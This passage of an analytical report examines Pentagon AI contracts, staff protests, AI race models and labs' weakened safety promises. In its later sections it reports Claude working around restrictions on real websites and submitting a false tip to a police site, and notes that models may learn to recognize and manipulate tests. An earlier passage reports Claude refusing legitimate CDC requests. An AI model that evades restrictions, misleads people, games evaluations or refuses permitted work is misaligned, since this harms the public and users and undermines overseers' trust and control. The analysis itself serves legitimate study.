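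OpenAI's amendment of 27 February also provides for its engineers to work inside the armed forces, including at combatant commands, which run American military operations. The section on "System Oversight" is entirely redacted. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet handed over the two companies' agreements for classified networks.

The most disputed clause describes "OpenAI Mission Models", which are designed for national security and have "minimal refusal rates". A refusal rate is how often a model declines requests, such as a request for ChatGPT to rank targets for an air strike. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document containing the clause was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later,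 and then said it was not the final version. OpenAI said that it had rejected the wording and the department had agreed to remove it.

The records are good evidence that the Pentagon asked for such models, since OpenAI itself called the document a draft the department had proposed. They do not show that OpenAI agreed. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and nothing in the release is marked as a draft. In the version of 27 February, however, the text under the same heading is blacked out, so the public cannot compare the two. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed.)

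Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. It could also mean fewer refusals of legitimate requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff have good reason to ask about dangerous germs, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

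A target for the overall refusal rate does not distinguish mistaken refusals of legitimate requests from correct refusals of unlawful ones. In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 40 requests in 1,000, of which 35 are legitimate and five are unlawful. Removing only the mistaken refusals lowers the rate to 0.5%, but removing every safeguard lowers it to zero, which looks better against the target. A contract that measured the two kinds of refusal separately would not reward engineers for removing every safeguard.

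### How staff responded

In response to the ultimatum to Anthropic, more than 300 Google employees and more than 60 OpenAI employees had signed an open letter by 27 February, TechCrunch reported. They asked their leaders to jointly refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused. In March a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned that month over the company's agreement.

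Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to stop Google from signing. *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, describes how he approached well-known researchers at a conference, including Yoshua Bengio, and then Jeff Dean, Google's most senior AI scientist. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, and senior managers insisted that Google would not give in. Turner wrote rules for government AI contracts in his own time, had experts in military and surveillance law review them, and took them to Dean over lunch. He also wrote directly to the chief executive. By Turner's account, nobody evaluated the proposal, and Google then quietly signed. Hassabis maintained that the company's AI principles had not changed.

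This is only Turner's account, and the managers he criticizes may have raised objections he never saw. The Pentagon might also have rejected his rules even if Google had adopted them, as he discusses. But Google could have asked for similar terms before signing, and nothing in his account suggests anyone told him why it did not.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had joined in 2023 to work on managing electricity grids. The day after Google announced its classified contract, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. She objected to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli armed forces, and in a farewell letter she urged colleagues to "stay human". Until she explained herself, a colleague could have taken her absence for ordinary leave,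 much as a commander could have taken some Israeli reservists' excuses at face value.

The protest against Project Maven in 2018 had been much larger and more successful.

| | Google, 2018 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000 | More than 300 by 27 February |
| Demand | Cancel the contract and never build warfare technology | Refuse two uses |
| What a refusal could cost the company | The contract and perhaps later ones | Possible exclusion from government work, as happened to Anthropic |
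| Result | Google let the contract expire and published limits | Google signed for classified networks |

The 2026 count covers only the first days of a letter written against a deadline, so it understates the eventual support. Even so, Google's parent company had more than twice as many employees as in 2018, and the share who signed was far below the one in twenty who had signed then. The 2026 signers also asked for much less than the 2018 signers had, but did not get it.

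Money explains little of the difference. A contract worth up to $200 million over two years is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, though the company may have hoped for larger contracts later. The threat of punishment probably mattered more, because Google had just seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from its other customers. The employees also could no longer hold the company to a published list of banned uses.

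General-purpose models had also weakened the engineers' position. In 2018 nine engineers could delay sensitive government work by refusing to build an air gap. A general-purpose model needs much less custom work, because the same model can write advertising copy and summarize intelligence reports. Anyone who improves it contributes to both uses, so an engineer who wants no part in military work may have to leave, as Liguori did. Few companies could easily replace a whole research team, but a few hundred signatures did not put Google at risk of losing one.

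### The case for cooperation

Companies and officials who favour military work make the serious argument that voters can remove a government that misuses its army but not the head of a software company. Amodei agrees that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier taking the work and keeping control over lawful uses, because commanders cannot plan around a critical system if they don't know when its maker will object.

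OpenAI's argument is about influence. It said a good future requires "real and deep collaboration" between the government and AI companies, and it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every company and to resolve the dispute with Anthropic. A company that works with the Pentagon can warn officers that a model is unreliable, and a company that replaced it might not. The Pentagon did find other suppliers within weeks of Anthropic's refusal. Many engineers would probably accept some version of this argument, since most of those RAND surveyed in 2022 were comfortable with a range of military uses.

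The argument about planning is a weaker objection to Anthropic's two bans than it sounds, because both were written down in advance and the company could not switch Claude off. It is a valid objection to granting exceptions by telephone, which the contract could have ruled out. OpenAI's revised surveillance terms suggest that the Pentagon would still negotiate over wording, at least with a company it did not want to make an example of.

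How strict "any lawful use" is also depends on who decides what is lawful. After 11 September 2001, the telephone companies cooperated with warrantless surveillance without being able to read the legal opinion that justified it. AI companies on classified networks may be no better informed. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had been used in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. OpenAI's engineers with security clearances might be able to find out in such a case, but secrecy rules could stop them from telling the colleagues who decide whether to renew the contract.

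## Safety practice in AI labs under race pressure, 2023–2026

AI companies had been using the word "race" for years, mostly about China, when Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 applied it to military AI. Race framing implies that whoever slows down will lose to a rival. In the simple model of testing time, it makes delay more harmful, because each day of testing also gives the rival a day to catch up. AI labs shortened their tests and loosened their safety promises between 2023 and 2026, but the rivals that worried them were mostly other American companies.

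### Where the race came from

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Companies soon used these fears to argue against regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that talk of a race could itself be dangerous because it might encourage developers to cut corners.

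The best-known argument for racing is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a June 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. He also warned that two countries in a close race would abandon caution. His solution was a long American lead. A country two years ahead could spend six months making its systems safe, which a two-month lead would not allow. This works only if the leader slows down to do the safety work, and if its earlier speed does not prompt the rival to speed up too. Aschenbrenner thought a safety treaty with China was fanciful.

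In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. MeriTalk reported that the top one was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. The newsletter Obsolete called the commission's evidence threadbare. In July 2025 the Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. At a conference in Shanghai that month, a Chinese participant said this made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules.

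OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the plan and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that such language turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into questions of national survival.

It is doubtful that China was racing to build AGI in the way Americans described. According to Transformer, China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, and in its five-year plan of March 2026 the government promises only to "explore development paths" towards it. The government had not pooled the country's computing power in one project, which a serious attempt would probably require. But the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and the government could change its plans without announcing it.

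### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing AI teams would give up. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

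A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s·e. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

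s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

If the result is above 1, teams choose complete safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. At e = 0.5, each chooses s = 1 and there is no disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's, which produce the following chances of disaster.

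| Situation | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 (skill matters more) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Describing AI development as a race mainly raises e, the measure of how bad each lab thinks it would be for the other to win. If an official convinces each of two labs that the other's victory would be a catastrophe, the labs move from the second row of the table to the first, even though neither the technology nor the rival has changed.

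When every team's capability is known, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by e, the hostility between teams, up to a maximum of 1. This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead allows more safety. But a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4 at e = 0.5 and only 0.2 at e = 1, so the hostility in his essay reduces the safety gained from the lead he wanted to protect.

The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes one winner, no regulator, and teams that cannot make agreements or check on each other. It also assumes that everyone knows exactly how much danger each shortcut adds, which no AI lab knows.

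Later models change who a disaster harms and how long the race lasts. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race takes many steps, and only a developer that skips precautions bears the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that a disaster harms everyone, and its result is bleaker. If coming second is bad enough, players race as though there were no danger, however large the catastrophe. This is probably because a player who holds back still suffers any disaster the rival causes.

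That reasoning assumes the rival will go ahead regardless. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, and that the benefits of racing may be smaller than they look. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether one side's restraint changes what the other does.

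### Experiments on racing

People seem to respond to a rival's restraint, at least in a simple game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, and the company in front when it ended won a prize. Winners who had played unsafely could lose everything, and the chance of this rose with their share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

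The researchers' advance predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In further analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. When the race was level and a player had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe than if the opponent had played safe.

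The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose safe development, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these associations may not be causal.

The experiment cannot measure the effect of race framing because every player was in a race. The players were also not AI developers, and their shortcuts risked only their own winnings.

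Zhang and Dafoe, in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested how messages about an AI race affected American public opinion. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that all respondents first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, which changed their views little. A warning from Elon Musk that the race could lead to catastrophic war reduced support for more military AI by 27%. A similar warning from Stephen Hawking had no clear effect, so the result may depend on the wording or the speaker. Even the comparison group had read about an arms race, so the study did not isolate the effect of race framing.

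Polls suggest that many Americans accept the idea of an AI race but don't want to give up safety to win it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important. In an April 2026 poll described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of several countries, found that people preferred safety to innovation in every use it covered, and favored international rules more strongly for military AI than for AI in policing or the workplace. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether race framing changes the safety decisions of people who build AI.

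### Shorter tests and weaker promises

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of new models from months to days. Its eight sources also described less thorough testing with fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which quotes one current tester as saying "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Automated tests and smaller updates might explain some of this large reduction. City AM named Google, Meta and xAI as competitors. OpenAI mainly risked losing customers if it delayed a release, a less serious consequence than the deaths that could have resulted from a late air-raid app.

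OpenAI revised its safety framework the same month. The framework is the company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they trigger. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The new framework also let OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, and to announce any adjustment. But if every company adopted such a clause, one developer's release of a poorly safeguarded system could lead all the others to weaken their own safeguards.

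Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when a new version of its framework dropped the promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. That promise dated from the first version, in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

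Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is reasonable, but the company conceded that the situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise because of what it expected competitors to do. In its place are goals for Anthropic, recommendations for the industry, and some commitments that apply only if the company can be confident that other developers are following the same rules. Unlike OpenAI's clause, which lets OpenAI do less if a rival does less, these commitments require Anthropic to do more if its rivals do.

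Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before pausing became expensive, which is when such a promise is most useful. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its word.

National-security pressure probably did not cause the change, although Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum on the same day. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. One of the goals archived in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is dated 19 February, five days before the ultimatum. The company was also refusing the Pentagon's demands that week.

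Commercial competition and rivalry with China can reinforce each other. When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A common rule would have let American companies test for longer without losing ground to each other. Opponents who invoked China helped preserve the commercial race, which companies then gave as a reason for weakening their own safety promises.

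Anthropic revised its framework four more times by July, and version 3.4 was still in force on 2 December 2026. Frequent revision can lead to normalization of deviance if people compare each version only with the one before it. Anthropic (2026) publishes every version with its changes marked, so outsiders can compare the current rules with those of 2023.

### METR's finding

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company considers it met if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, so if the effective computing power behind a model normally grew ninefold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold.

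In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered this danger among others. METR, an independent evaluator, later said that the report understated the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, drew on internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably explained most of the increase. Five days later Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress.

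METR's finding does not show why the August report understated progress. A company has a motive to understate progress that would oblige it to adopt expensive safeguards, but this company could also have misjudged something that was changing quickly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The race model partly supports that concern, since knowledge of capabilities often makes teams less careful. The redactions also prevent readers from checking METR's conclusion.

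### Restraint during the race

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to slow down, writing that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and that safety work needed time to catch up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Within two days, leaders of other large AI companies had supported the call (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

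The company had paused releases nine months after giving up its promise to pause. But the pause is voluntary, so the company can end it at any time, and it can still use new models for its own research, where METR found the acceleration. Amodei also still framed AI development as a race. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected stopping AI development altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

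Anthropic had already suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October. It reported that Claude, during evaluations and internal use, had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but still chose to protect outsiders, even though the suspension probably made some tests less realistic.

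A Chinese company also gave up some performance for safety. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The sacrifice was modest, since the previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot also later published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so other people can retrain it. Removing the material is still evidence against the assumption that Chinese developers will use any American company's safety measures to get ahead.

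On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet. They had told the American government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. Both companies gave up the great scientific prestige that publishing would have brought, but secrecy was also in their interest because their own systems depend on secure cryptography.

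Governments have gone less far. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Researchers had stayed in contact while relations were worse. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes one such meeting, held at Fudan University in March to compare the two countries' rules for advanced AI. Given these talks, Aschenbrenner looks too confident in dismissing a treaty, although they have not yet produced any limit that either country could check.

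### Are the labs at war?

AI labs have a weaker case for wartime exceptions than Ukraine's developers had, even if the possible stakes are larger.

| | Manhattan Project | Ukraine's developers | AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the threat observed or inferred? | Inferred | Observed | Rivals' products observed, their plans inferred |
| How fast do mistakes show? | After the first test or use | Failed drones in days, civilian deaths rarely | Ordinary faults quickly, hidden ones late |
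| Who bears them? | Mostly people in Japan | Ukrainians and people near the targets | Users and the public everywhere |
| Can the emergency end? | Yes, with the war | Yes, with the war | No agreed end |

A lab can test a rival's model the day it comes out, but it has to guess what the rival has not released. The Manhattan Project's scientists also had to guess about Germany's bomb program, and they were wrong for about two years. Labs can observe commercial losses directly, but losing a customer is not the kind of emergency that justified skipping tests in Ukraine.

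Some mistakes by AI models take a long time to discover. In July 2026 Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the incident took two months to be detected and reported. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that models may become better at recognizing and manipulating tests. A lab could then learn about some faults only when a model is in real use, just as the builders of Reagan's missile shield would have learned about some faults only during an attack.

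The worst AI disasters would also harm the people who caused them, just as igniting the atmosphere would have harmed the Manhattan Project physicists. Checking for that risk caused the physicists almost no delay, but a pause can delay an AI lab by months, and developers may conclude that a rival will create the same danger anyway.

Ukraine's fast weapons approvals are valid only in wartime, but the AI race has no agreed end. Aschenbrenner thought it would end with superintelligence, while David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". A company that relaxes its rules until the race is won might never have to restore them.

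### Safeguards from the earlier cases

Expiry dates could limit such exceptions. Each exception would lapse after, say, 90 days unless a named person signed for it again. Different people should review each renewal, because similar deadlines helped senior officials change the NSA's surveillance programme in 2004 only after new lawyers had examined it. Expiry dates would help less in a race with no end, because the reason for one renewal would always apply to the next.

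The best recent evidence for using outside reviewers is METR's work at Anthropic, which corrected a report the company had written about itself. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. But Anthropic chose to let these reviewers in and could redact what METR wrote. Outside reviewers can also have a stake in their findings, as Parnas said of the missile-shield panel. Reviewers are independent only if their income and access do not depend on the company's approval. Publishing their findings can also speed up a race if it reveals to rivals how far ahead the leader is. Reviewers could reduce this problem by publishing whether a company has kept its safety rules, while giving technical details only to a regulator.

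Employees who are protected from retaliation can report problems that reviewers miss. Anthropic's policy for reporting breaches of its framework forbids retaliation, which many witnesses at the NSA had feared. But protection does not help employees who lack the facts. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalized that "I could never really tell what we had promised". Protection also does not make managers listen, and Google's staff protested openly in 2026 and still lost. Dissent is more likely to succeed when employees can take it to someone with the power to stop a release.

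User reports quickly reveal faults that users notice, as with Ukraine's drones and the Patriot's clock. But people have little reason to report a model that helps them do something dangerous. Companies can look for some of those faults themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic said it had met its goal of building an automated system that finds ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as outsiders competing for rewards. Anthropic both set that goal and judged the result. Such a system also finds only the kinds of fault that its designers tell it to look for.

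People affected by an AI agent also need a way to report it, even if they aren't customers. The false tip in Philadelphia was marked as spam. Even if a police officer had suspected that an AI sent it, the officer would have needed to know which company to call.
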